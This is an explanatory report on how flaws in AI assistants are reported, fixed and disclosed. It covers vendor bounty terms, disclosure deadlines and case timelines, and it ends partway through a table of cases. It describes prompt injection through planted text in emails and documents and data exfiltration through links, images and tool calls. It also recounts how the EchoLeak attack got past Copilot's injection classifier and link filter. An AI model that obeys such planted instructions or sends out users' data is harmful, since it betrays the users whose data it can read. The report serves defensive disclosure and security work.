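# Disclosing and patching vulnerabilities in AI assistants, and finding out whether they were exploited

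## How flaws in AI assistants are reported, fixed and made public

An AI assistant is a product in which a language model answers users and can read their data or act through tools. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and the coding assistants that programmers run in an editor or a terminal. When researchers find that an assistant can leak data or act for an attacker, they usually report the flaw privately to the vendor and publish it after a fix or an agreed date. This practice, called coordinated or responsible disclosure, is decades older than AI assistants and was developed for software that customers install and update themselves. Most assistants run on the vendor's servers, which changes who learns of a flaw, who can check the fix, and who holds the evidence if someone exploited the flaw earlier.

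### How an assistant leaks data

An assistant's access depends on what the user or employer has connected to it. A plain chatbot can read the conversation and any uploaded files. A workplace assistant can search a mailbox, a calendar and shared documents. A browsing agent can open pages where the user is already logged in, and a coding assistant can read a whole code repository and run commands. The assistant normally has the same access rights as the user.

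Prompt injection uses an assistant's access to data against its user. An attacker places text in material the assistant reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. Suppose an employee asks a workplace assistant what is new on a project. The assistant searches for matching passages, and one comes from an outsider's email that contains an instruction to look up private data. The model receives the question, the company's documents and the email as one continuous sequence, with nothing that reliably marks which words it should obey. If it follows the instruction in the email, the access controls allow the lookup because the request comes from the employee's own account.

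The attacker still has to move the data to a place they control, a step that security researchers call exfiltration. A link in the assistant's answer can include the data in its web address and send it when the user clicks. An image can do the same without a click, because the program that displays the answer fetches the image automatically. A tool call also works if the assistant can send messages or contact outside services.

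In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". He counts EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as another case of a pattern already seen in a dozen products. By his analysis, a vendor can stop the leak by removing any one of the three. However, an assistant is useful mostly because it can read private data and outside text, which may be hostile.

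Some leaks involve no injection. A fault in the vendor's systems may show one user's data to another, or an eavesdropper may infer something about a conversation from patterns in its encrypted traffic. People who find these leaks report them through the same channels.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

Security teams and safety researchers use different words for problems in AI assistants, and the choice of word can determine where a report is sent. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a shared reporting form of the same name, defines four of these terms. The broadest is "flaw", a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. An "incident" is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. A set of conditions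 that may lead to an incident is called a "hazard" by safety engineers and a "vulnerability" by security professionals, who use the word for threats to software security.

Because the definition of a flaw is shared, the FLARE-AI form sorts flaws with a yes-or-no question about whether someone with bad intent could use them. Reporters must also state whether the flaw has already caused harm. The broad definition draws on *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, a 2024 proposal by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee to give AI developers a counterpart to the security world's process that would also cover harms outside security.

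By these definitions, a researcher's proof of concept (a demonstration made for testing) establishes a vulnerability but not an incident, which requires a real event. A finder who has tested only on their own accounts can rarely tell whether an incident has happened, because any traces are held by the vendor and its customers.

### Between secrecy and full disclosure

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated vulnerability disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC published the handbook in August 2017 as *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, and it continues online.

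CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes several options, and coordinated disclosure is a compromise among them. Under non-disclosure, everyone keeps the flaw secret, sometimes under a legal agreement, in the hope that attackers will not find it. Under private disclosure, the vendor tells only its own customers. Limited disclosure gives the public enough information to act on but withholds the proof of concept. Full disclosure releases everything, sometimes before the vendor has heard of the problem, on the theory that users can then protect themselves and press for a fix. It also lets other researchers check the finding. CERT/CC points out that there is little evidence on how well secrecy works, because the flaws in question are by definition hidden.

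Earlier Carnegie Mellon research, cited in CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?*, concluded that neither telling everyone at once nor telling no one is best for society. Between those extremes, people mostly disagree about who sets the disclosure date. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, reports that its researchers let vendors choose the timing for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore adopted disclosure deadlines, publishing after a fixed number of days whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for the older arrangement, though the phrase ordinarily covers both.

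Two international standards describe how vendors should handle vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018) covers receiving reports and publishing information about remedies. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019) covers how vendors investigate and repair vulnerabilities between those steps. ISO/IEC confirmed the disclosure standard, 29147, in May 2024 and in October 2025 registered a project to revise it.

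### From discovery to publication

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an adaptation of ISO/IEC 30111, divides the work among a finder, a reporter (often the same person), a vendor, a deployer who runs the product, and sometimes a coordinator who mediates. The finder discovers the flaw and writes it up, and the reporter submits it. With AI products, cases already stall at submission. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited which flaw. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. Reporting forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's page at Bugcrowd, a company that hosts such programmes, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

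A flaw that several vendors share takes more work to disclose because the finder has to notify each one. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same weakness. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers information from traces such as network traffic. The researchers notified 28 model providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI and Microsoft deployed defences between August and October, other providers declined to, and several had still not answered repeated messages when the researchers published in November. A coordinator can do part of this work. FLARE-AI now sends reports to CERT/CC's case-handling platform, where specialists review each one and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close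 a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

The next step is triage, in which someone at the vendor, or at a company it hires, decides whether the report describes a security vulnerability and who should look at it. This takes up to two business days, according to Microsoft's guide for people who report vulnerabilities. The main threat to meeting such times is the volume of reports. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, complained of "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models, in a message that Greg (2026) quotes on an Openwall mailing list. Three months later, more than 700 people registered for a forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, where the growing number of reports was one of the community's concerns, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026).

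The vendor then tries to reproduce the flaw. Microsoft allows a few days to two weeks for this, depending on how complex the problem is and how detailed the report is. *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, from Microsoft's security response centre, states that the speed of repair depends on how quickly staff can establish the root cause, severity and impact. It also announces stricter rules on the completeness of reports from October 20, 2026. Writing a complete report about an assistant can be hard. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, because an assistant such as Claude comes in several versions and modes and also runs inside other companies' products. Most forms ask for the model's name and leave the other details to free text.

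Once the flaw is reproducible, the vendor rates its severity, commonly with a CVSS score from 0 to 10. The formula for the score takes into account whether the flaw can be attacked over a network, what privileges the attack needs, whether a victim has to do something, and how badly the flaw damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under version 3.1, an easy attack over a network that needs no account and exposes all of a component's data, without altering anything, scores 7.5. If the victim must first click something, the score drops to 6.5. Microsoft also has its own severity scale for AI systems, under which a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without any action by that user.

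The rating determines what happens next. Microsoft sends important and critical cases to its engineers. It closes low and moderate ones, along with those it judges to be "by design". The researcher's portal then lists the closed cases as "Complete", which Microsoft warns does not mean the vulnerability has been fixed. A researcher who disagrees can dispute the decision or publish the finding. When a vendor declines to issue a patch, Project Zero makes its technical report public, with an assessment of the vendor's response.

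According to Microsoft, writing the fix usually takes longer than any other stage, and the finder hears less during it. Someone should then test the fix. In the CERT/CC scheme, the reporter confirms that it works. Microsoft's list of stages has no such step, and a case manager notifies the finder when the fix is out. Retesting has caught mistakes. Google Project Zero reports that on several occasions a vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.

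Many vendors pay for valid reports through a bug bounty, a standing offer of rewards with rules about which reports qualify. The money comes with conditions on publication. Microsoft may refuse a bounty to a finder who does not follow coordinated disclosure, and may bar that person from later programmes. HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, has a setting that allows publication only with the vendor's explicit approval. If the vendor does nothing, the report stays private, according to HackerOne's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A finder who follows the rules then cannot publish the report, even after the flaw is fixed.

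The vendor may publish an advisory that describes the vulnerability and its fix, and the finder may write an article about it. The flaw may also get a CVE record, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and guidance summarised by CPO Magazine encourages any organisation that expects regular vulnerability reports to become one. Large vendors commonly number flaws in their own products. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) listed 219 CVE records in one monthly release, each with a CVSS severity score.

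### Where assistants depart from installed software

In the CERT/CC sequence, the public learns of a flaw before the last phase, deployment, because the people who run the software have to install the patch and need to know why. With a hosted assistant, this order is reversed. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* notes that a cloud provider can be both vendor and deployer. The vendor can therefore make a server-side fix, a repair on its own systems that customers don't have to install, and only then consider whether to tell anyone.

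Fixing a flaw on the vendor's servers is mostly good for users, because the repair can reach all of them within hours or days. It also gives attackers less information. Project Zero has seen attackers study published patches to work out the underlying vulnerability, and a change inside a vendor's data centre leaves no patch to study. Defenders lose the same information. Customers cannot compare the old version with the new one or keep a copy of the old one for testing, and outsiders can no longer verify that the flaw existed. The most practical reason to publish the flaw is also gone, because customers don't have to do anything for the fix to take effect, though they may still want to know whether their data leaked before it.

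The same text can also produce a leak on one attempt and a harmless answer on the next, and vendors change models and settings between a report and its review. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for safety and abuse risks that accepts prompt injection by a third party only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. A vendor needs some threshold like this to keep chance outputs out of the queue, but an attacker can succeed with a less reliable attack by repeating it. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

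The same arithmetic makes a retest weaker evidence than it looks. A single failure of that one-in-ten attack is almost no evidence that the flaw is fixed, and it takes 29 straight failures to bring the chance of missing a flaw that is still there below 5 percent. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) avoids this problem in its automated tests of repairs for *LiLCVE*, a collection of 116 repairable vulnerabilities in software that contains a language model. It replaces the unpredictable part with fixed, recorded attack inputs, and runs several variants of each attack that share its root cause. Such a test can establish that the surrounding software no longer does harm when the model misbehaves, but measuring how often the model misbehaves requires repeated trials on the live product.

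Variation in an assistant's behavior can lead reviewers to dismiss a real flaw, as a 2026 ChatGPT case shows. Adam Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, reports that during ordinary use the assistant gave him what looked like another person's medical records. Reviewers closed his report as "Not reproducible" and marked a follow-up as a duplicate. OpenAI later reopened the case after an internal review validated a technical issue that arose "only in narrow conditions", gave it the top priority rating, paid $2,000 and fixed it. Uzonyi acknowledges that no prompt injection was involved, although the title of his report mentions it.

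It is unclear whether the records were real. Uzonyi writes in his abstract that the vendor confirmed they were authentic, but the case history he reproduces includes a statement that OpenAI did not confirm this. Either way, a language model can invent a convincing medical file, so an outsider cannot tell a leak from a fabrication, even by rerunning the prompt. Only someone who can compare the output with the vendor's stored data can tell, and Uzonyi wants this check done before a reviewer closes any report of this kind.

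In conventional software, an engineer can often find the faulty line and correct it. Prompt injection works because the model cannot reliably tell whose words it is reading, and no vendor can patch that quickly. Vendors can add filters quickly, but a filter that blocks the exact text in a report can stop the researcher's demonstration and still miss a reworded attack. Willison recounts that in the EchoLeak case, an email worded differently from what Copilot's classifier for hostile instructions was looking for got past it, and a filter on outgoing links covered the usual way of writing a link but missed a rarer one. Blocking the route by which data leaves, or making the assistant ask before it sends anything, holds up better because it does not depend on recognising the attack. A vendor may mark an injection flaw as fixed after any of these repairs.

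Coding assistants and plug-ins are the exception to much of this, because many of them are programs on the user's own machine, such as editor extensions or command-line tools, even though the model they call runs on the vendor's servers. If the flaw is in the local program, for instance in how it asks permission to run a command, the vendor has to release a new version and the user has to install it. Some users switch off automatic updates or pin an old version so that their tools behave predictably, and they remain exposed after the fix is released. The older system of CVE records suits these products well, because a record can name the affected versions and an administrator can check for them. However, attackers can also download the old and new versions and compare them to look for the flaw.

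## What vendors' policies and researchers' deadlines require

Before anyone reports a flaw in an assistant, the vendor has published terms on which reports it accepts, what it pays for them, and what a finder may test and publish. Some finders also have their own disclosure deadline, which applies whether or not the vendor agrees to it. Such a deadline can conflict with the vendor's terms. Microsoft takes the bounty away from a finder who sets a timetable for the fix, while Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced in November 2026 that they would give other vendors less time.

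### What 264 vendors put in writing

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) made the first systematic study of how vendors' disclosure policies treat AI. They took 264 companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market-research firm, of nine kinds of AI product, including foundation models, code assistants and data-science platforms. They excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website. To find each vendor's policy, they searched security.txt files (a standard place for a website to list its security contact), bounty platforms and search engines, then checked the company's own site.

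The authors found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36 percent of the sample. They may have missed a few channels, but they expect that a researcher with a flaw to report would have the same trouble finding them. Forty percent of the vendors pay bounties, 16 percent have a policy but offer no money, and 21 companies give little more than a contact address.

The search produced 168 documents. The researchers sorted the text under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and within the rules). Only 48 vendors, 18 percent of the sample, mentioned AI risks. The team divided the relevant text from those 48 into 422 passages. Two authors independently coded the same random 100 and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of them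 then coded the rest.

The researchers also counted how often the policies put a type of flaw in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
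| Hallucination (invented statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are easy to misread because the counts are small. The 71 percent for prompt injection is ten out of 14 mentions in a sample of 264 vendors, so fewer than 4 percent of all the vendors promise in writing to accept it. Vendors that make no such promise may still fix these flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has a policy that doesn't mention AI, but it has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection.

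Vendors accept a flaw most readily when the policy describes it by its result. If a stranger can read a customer's files, the vendor has a security problem, whether the cause is a faulty database query or a hostile email that a model obeyed. On this view, AI flaws need no policy of their own. Piao and colleagues think most vendors agree, since 82 percent have written nothing specific to AI. The opposing view is that a flaw should be classified by how it can be repaired. OpenAI used to exclude model security issues from its bounty, arguing that they are not separate faults that someone can fix directly. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguished security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with useful features and which the company can only make harder to exploit on a large scale.

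Prompt injection results from how models read text, which no vendor can repair directly, but a mailbox leaked through it is an ordinary breach of confidentiality. A report is therefore more likely to be accepted if it demonstrates stolen data than if it demonstrates a model failing to follow its instructions. Vendors' stated reasons for exclusions support this. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five excluded flaws that a reviewer could not reliably reproduce. Only two argued that a patch was impossible.

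Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 (17 percent) proactive, because these companies tell researchers what to do with an AI flaw. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and publish definitions, examples or testing guides. Another 29 add AI products or attack types to an existing list, and eight pay nothing for AI problems but offer a separate address for reporting them. They call 115 vendors (44 percent) silent, because these have some way to receive reports but have not updated their policies for AI. They call the remaining 103 (39 percent) restrictive. That label makes refusal look more common than it is, because only seven of these vendors, such as Tripadvisor, explicitly turn AI reports away. The other 96 have no channel for reporting any kind of flaw.

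These placements go out of date quickly. The researchers found 205 AI-related changes in archived policies between 2018 and August 2025, most from 2023 onwards. OpenAI was one of the eight companies with only a separate address, but seven months after the study's data ended, it opened a bounty that pays for some prompt injections.

Few vendors tell finders in advance how much they will pay for an AI flaw. Only 33 programmes published rewards that applied to AI flaws, and 20 of those used their ordinary price list. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity and four paid less, but none paid more than its highest conventional reward. Policies that mention AI are more likely to commit to response times (65 percent, against 31 percent of policies that do not mention it) and to offer researchers a safe harbour, meaning written legal protection (67 percent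 against 18). The time commitments range from a fixed limit of 90 days to a promise to reply as soon as possible.

Piao and colleagues studied vendors' written terms and sent no reports, so their data don't show whether vendors reply in the time they promise or how reviewers apply a phrase like "demonstrable impact". Ten vendors run invitation-only programmes whose scope outsiders cannot read. OpenAI had a well-developed bounty when its reviewers mistakenly closed Adam Uzonyi's report as not reproducible, and a reader of its policy could not have predicted that mistake or the later reversal.

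The study is also a poor guide to whether attackers used the flaws. It compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents, 11 percent of which involved a breach of privacy. But it warns that databases of such incidents may omit security failures because the vendor fixed the flaw quietly or nobody detected the attacker.

### One report for several recipients

A finder who has read the policies may still not know where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues, whose survey of 12 reporting systems includes one run by Anthropic, one by Google and two by OpenAI, sort the difficulties into five design problems:

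- Researchers have trouble finding the channels and learning what will happen to a report.
- Each system has its own scope and its own categories of flaw and harm.
- Forms differ in the information they ask for and often omit what engineers need.
- Recipients seldom share reports, so the finder has to notify everyone.
- Most systems give no guidance for cases in which merely possessing the evidence may be a crime, chiefly sexual images of children.

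The systems also differ in ways that could decide whether a cautious person reports at all. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the one run by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published or is about to, although recipients told the researchers that they need this information to decide which cases to handle first. The omission will matter more as deadlines shorten, because a vendor that does not ask for the planned publication date may lose part of a 30-day period before it learns of the deadline.

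FLARE-AI lets the finder fill in one form and choose who receives the report. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can run to about 30. The software produces a file that other organisations' systems can read automatically. If the finder names a model, the software searches a list of dozens of recipients and suggests the model's developer and the coordinators and incident databases that deal with that model. The site stores nothing by default, and the finder can also download the report and send it by hand.

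Sharing reports removes repeated paperwork, but more people then know about a flaw that nobody has fixed. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason not to store reports centrally. Also, if one recipient publishes early, the others have less time to fix the flaw. The evidence for the design is preliminary. Security researchers tested prototypes by filing reports on real flaws they had found before, and the team fixed the confusing terms and missing options that the testers encountered. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether vendors receive reports sooner or repair flaws faster.

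### Terms at four large vendors

OpenAI divides the reports it receives between two bounties. The newer safety bounty covers third-party prompt injection that meets its reproducibility threshold, and other harmful actions by agents if the finder can point to plausible and material harm. Flaws that give someone access beyond their permissions go to the older security bounty, and staff may move a report from one to the other. Jailbreaks are out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. Anyone who tests an assistant's connections to outside tools must also obey those services' terms. The announcement doesn't list reward amounts or include a safe-harbour clause.

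Anthropic takes vulnerability reports about its systems through HackerOne. Its form has five required fields and is the only one from an AI developer in Longpre and colleagues' comparison that accepts anonymous reports. The company also invites reports about the safety of its models. Piao and colleagues note that it has expanded its bounty to cover weaknesses in the models' safeguards, which most vendors leave out.

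Google has a bug bounty programme dedicated to AI products. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* explains that the company moved AI-related abuse issues into this programme so that one set of rules and reward tables would cover them. Complaints about a model's output should go through the product's feedback button, which records the model version and the context that engineers need. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in the rest.

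Google is also about to publish more of the reports it receives. Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically release any report submitted from December 1, 2026 that earns at least $10,000 from its main bounty, once 30 days have passed since the fix and seven since the reward. Finders can propose edits and stay anonymous. Google does not mention the AI bounty in this announcement. If the rule covers that bounty, a data leak from an assistant would qualify only if its reward was at or near the top of the price list. The public would hear of a leak that earned less only if somebody chose to write about it.

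Microsoft's reward for reporting a flaw depends on which Copilot has it. The *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer assistant and pays from $100 to $30,000. A critical flaw that discloses information earns $12,000 with a complete report and $1,200 with an incomplete one. The programme normally pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, or for leaking the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model. Microsoft may also refuse to pay for any vulnerability pattern if it is already investigating a broad remedy. Prompt injection is such a pattern, so the clause gives the company considerable discretion.

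A different product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, gives access to an employer's documents and mail. Its dedicated bounty ran only from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and Microsoft restricted it to participants in one hacking event. At other times, a finder can use a general rule that Microsoft introduced in December 2025, which makes any critical vulnerability eligible for a bounty if it directly and demonstrably affects the company's online services (Microsoft, 2025). The rule does not guarantee eligibility for flaws one severity level lower.

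Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on November 20, 2026, require a finder to keep the report confidential until Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and to hold back detailed attack code for another 30 days. A finder who imposes a timetable at any stage forfeits the bounty. Microsoft says it will "endeavor to address" reports in a timely manner but doesn't specify a number of days. A finder who disagrees with a decision on severity or payment has 30 days to ask for a review, and can ask only once.

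Microsoft treats good-faith research as authorised if researchers follow its testing rules. A tester who comes across data they have no right to see must stop, notify Microsoft and delete the data, and must not take the flaw any further than an initial proof of concept. This protects customers from well-meaning testers, but it also prevents testers who comply from exploring how much data the flaw exposed or looking for signs that someone else had already exploited it.

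### Shorter deadlines from Project Zero and Anthropic

From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and allowed another 30 for users to install the patch. On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule, "Full X", in *Policy and Disclosure*. The team now publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028. Vendors must fix the flaw and users must install the patch within the same period, so if a vendor ships its patch on day 85 of 90, users have five days to install it before the team publishes the details.

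The team dropped most of its special cases, including the grace period. It will still publish early if the vendor asks or others have already made the details public. Flaws under active attack fall under a separate Google policy. The team may make a rare exception for hardware, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

Silvanovich's reasons all stem from how language models have changed the work of finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers find vulnerabilities faster, and several parties are more likely to find the same one. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details for a month after the patch protects nobody and may give users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. It can no longer negotiate with each vendor over whether a flaw is fixed or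 deserves more time, and a fixed date makes those negotiations unnecessary.

Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often, and they raised three objections. Cutting the deadline immediately would give attackers details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. Engineers might also fix a flaw reported by Project Zero before a more serious one that came with no deadline. And a vendor that saw no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. The gradual schedule addresses the first and third objections but does little about the second, because any deadline that only some finders impose distorts priorities.

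Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's own deadline for flaws it finds in other people's software. The limit drops from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. If a maintainer does not respond, the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It keeps a seven-day limit for flaws under active exploitation, and it will agree to a longer timetable for software that is hard to update or for a flaw in a technical standard. Findings from AI that no human has reviewed are exempt.

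Anthropic argues that the old norms assumed repairs move at human speed and two people rarely find the same bug, and that neither assumption still holds. It agrees with Project Zero about rediscovery but differs on two other points. Anthropic ties its deadline to severity, while Silvanovich rejects severity as a guide because attackers can find a mild flaw as easily as a serious one. Anthropic also still waits after a patch is available before it releases full technical details, though it has cut the wait from 45 days to 30. That month achieves little if attackers can work out a flaw from its patch as quickly as Silvanovich believes, but it protects some users who are slow to update if weaker attackers still need the write-up.

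The shorter periods come at a bad time for the people who have to make the repairs. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google itself stopped taking product reports in its open-source bounty in October, after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Anthropic accepts that it may be adding to the pressure on maintainers. It offers guidance with each report, includes a patch or workaround where possible, and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many findings at once. Its own record suggests that deadlines are flexible in practice. When it announced the change, some of the serious flaws it had reported were already past the old 90-day limit and still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

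Both policies cover flaws that Project Zero and Anthropic find, not flaws that outside researchers report in Gemini or Claude. Neither policy commits Google or Anthropic to repairing its own assistant within 30 days or any other period. Google promises to fix reported flaws in its products within "a sensible timeframe". Independent researchers can use the shorter deadlines when they report a flaw in an assistant, but at Microsoft they would lose the bounty by doing so.

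### Which arguments apply to a hosted assistant

The two teams wrote their deadlines largely with installed software in mind, and only some of their arguments also apply to software that runs on a vendor's own servers.

Several people can find the same flaw in an AI assistant, because anyone with an account can probe the live system, often using only ordinary text, and can have another model write the attempts. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. That count covers far more than assistants, and without the total number of reports, we can't tell how much more likely it has become that a second person will find any given flaw. Anthropic has also observed more rediscovery but gives no figure.

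How much a shorter deadline helps depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw independently. Suppose an attacker has the same small chance of finding it each day. At 1 percent a day, the chance of discovery is about 60 percent within 90 days and 26 percent within 30 days. At 0.1 percent a day, the figures are about 9 and 3 percent. A shorter deadline could prevent a great deal of harm at the higher rate, but might not be worth the disruption at the lower one. At either rate, users gain only if the vendor repairs the flaw sooner, because if the deadline passes without a fix, the flaw becomes public while attackers can still use it.

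The argument about patches mostly doesn't apply to AI assistants, because attackers can't compare the code before and after a server-side fix. It still applies to coding assistants and plug-ins that run on the user's machine, where the case for a short deadline is as strong as for any other program.

Microsoft asks for 30 days of silence after a fix, and Google allows at least as long before automatic publication. The case for this delay is weaker in a hosted service, where users don't need time to install the fix because the vendor can move them all to the repaired version itself. A better reason to wait is that the fix may be incomplete, and a month gives the vendor time to look for variants that a new filter misses. The flaw may also work on competitors' assistants, as in the Whisper Leak case, and some of those vendors may be slow to respond. Both are reasons to delay publishing the attack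 details, but not to withhold the fact that the flaw existed.

Project Zero has had difficulty deciding what counts as fixed, and the problem is worse for assistants than for most software. Silvanovich writes that the question has always been hardest for code that vendors do not ship to users, and expects it to get harder as vendors turn to measures other than patches, such as temporarily disabling part of a program. With prompt injection, a vendor may have added a filter, changed the model or blocked one route for getting data out, but the finder sees only that the demonstration no longer works. If the publication date is set in advance, the two sides don't have to agree on whether the vulnerability is fixed, and the finder can describe what the vendor changed and which attacks still seem possible.

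Neither policy addresses the time that the vendor of a hosted assistant may need just to reproduce a flaw. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes staff who repeat a prompt without success and cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour turns up about once in a hundred attempts. They would need 299 independent attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that rare. A script can run those in an afternoon, so chance alone hardly justifies months of delay. Missing information is the greater obstacle, because staff may not know which model version, settings and documents were involved. Microsoft partly addresses this by asking Copilot researchers for a conversation ID.

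The more serious objection to 30 days is that nobody can fix prompt injection in that time. A vendor under pressure might block the reported example and stop there, much as the vendors feared that deadlines would distort their priorities. However, a company that runs the service can contain a leak long before it finds a fix. It can stop the assistant from loading outside images, require confirmation before it sends a message, or switch off the affected feature for everyone. Makers of installed software rarely have that option. Thirty days therefore seems reasonable for containment, and arguably generous, but no deadline will produce a model that reliably distinguishes its user's instructions from an attacker's.

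If the vendor misses the date, the finder can publish in stages. Customers cannot patch a hosted assistant, but many can disconnect a mailbox or turn off a connector if they know which feature is at risk. With limited disclosure, in CERT/CC's sense, the finder would identify that feature but withhold the working attack. Publishing an easily copied prompt in full would help attackers more than customers, at least until the vendor had blocked the attack.

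Anthropic's seven-day limit for flaws under active exploitation is the hardest rule to apply to hosted assistants. With installed software, a finder or a security company may find an attack on a victim's machines and start the shorter clock. With a hosted assistant, much of the evidence is in the vendor's logs, and the testing rules forbid the finder to look for more. Unless a victim notices something, usually only the vendor can tell that the seven-day limit applies, even though the limit is meant to make the vendor act faster.

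## How long fixes took in published cases

Finders or journalists have given at least approximate dates for both the private report and the fix for five of eight published data-leak flaws in Microsoft's Copilots and ChatGPT. The fastest fix took eight days and the slowest more than seven months. Only the two fastest, both by OpenAI, certainly met the 90-day deadline that Project Zero applies today.

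### Eight cases and five repair times

Four of the flaws were in Microsoft's products. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed no click. Aim Security, which found it, told Microsoft in January 2025 and published the details on June 11, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* dates the server-side fix to May.

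Varonis, which sells data-security software, found the other three. Each attack begins when the victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link. Reprompt and CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the free consumer assistant. SearchLeak affected the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches an employee's mail, calendar and company files. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) does not give the date the flaw was reported, but the security news site Red Hot Cyber dates the report to August 31, 2025 and the fix to January 13, 2026.

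The other four were in ChatGPT. ShadowLeak, found by the security company Radware, exposed Gmail data through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*. According to Radware's timeline, it reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Check Point, another security company, found two flaws. One, described in Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), was a route to the internet from the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. The other bypassed Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's outgoing requests so that stolen data cannot leave. The security firm Parameter showed that a public link to a shared ChatGPT conversation could expose the private chats of anyone who opened it.

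| Case | Reported | Acknowledged | Fixed | Published | Days from report to fix | Bounty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Jan 2025 | | May 2025 | Jun 11, 2025 | 90–150 | | CVSS 9.3 |
| Reprompt | Aug 31, 2025 | | Jan 13, 2026 | Jan 2026 | 135 | | |
| SearchLeak | | | by Jun 4, 2026 | Jun 15, 2026 | | | Critical, CVSS 6.5 |
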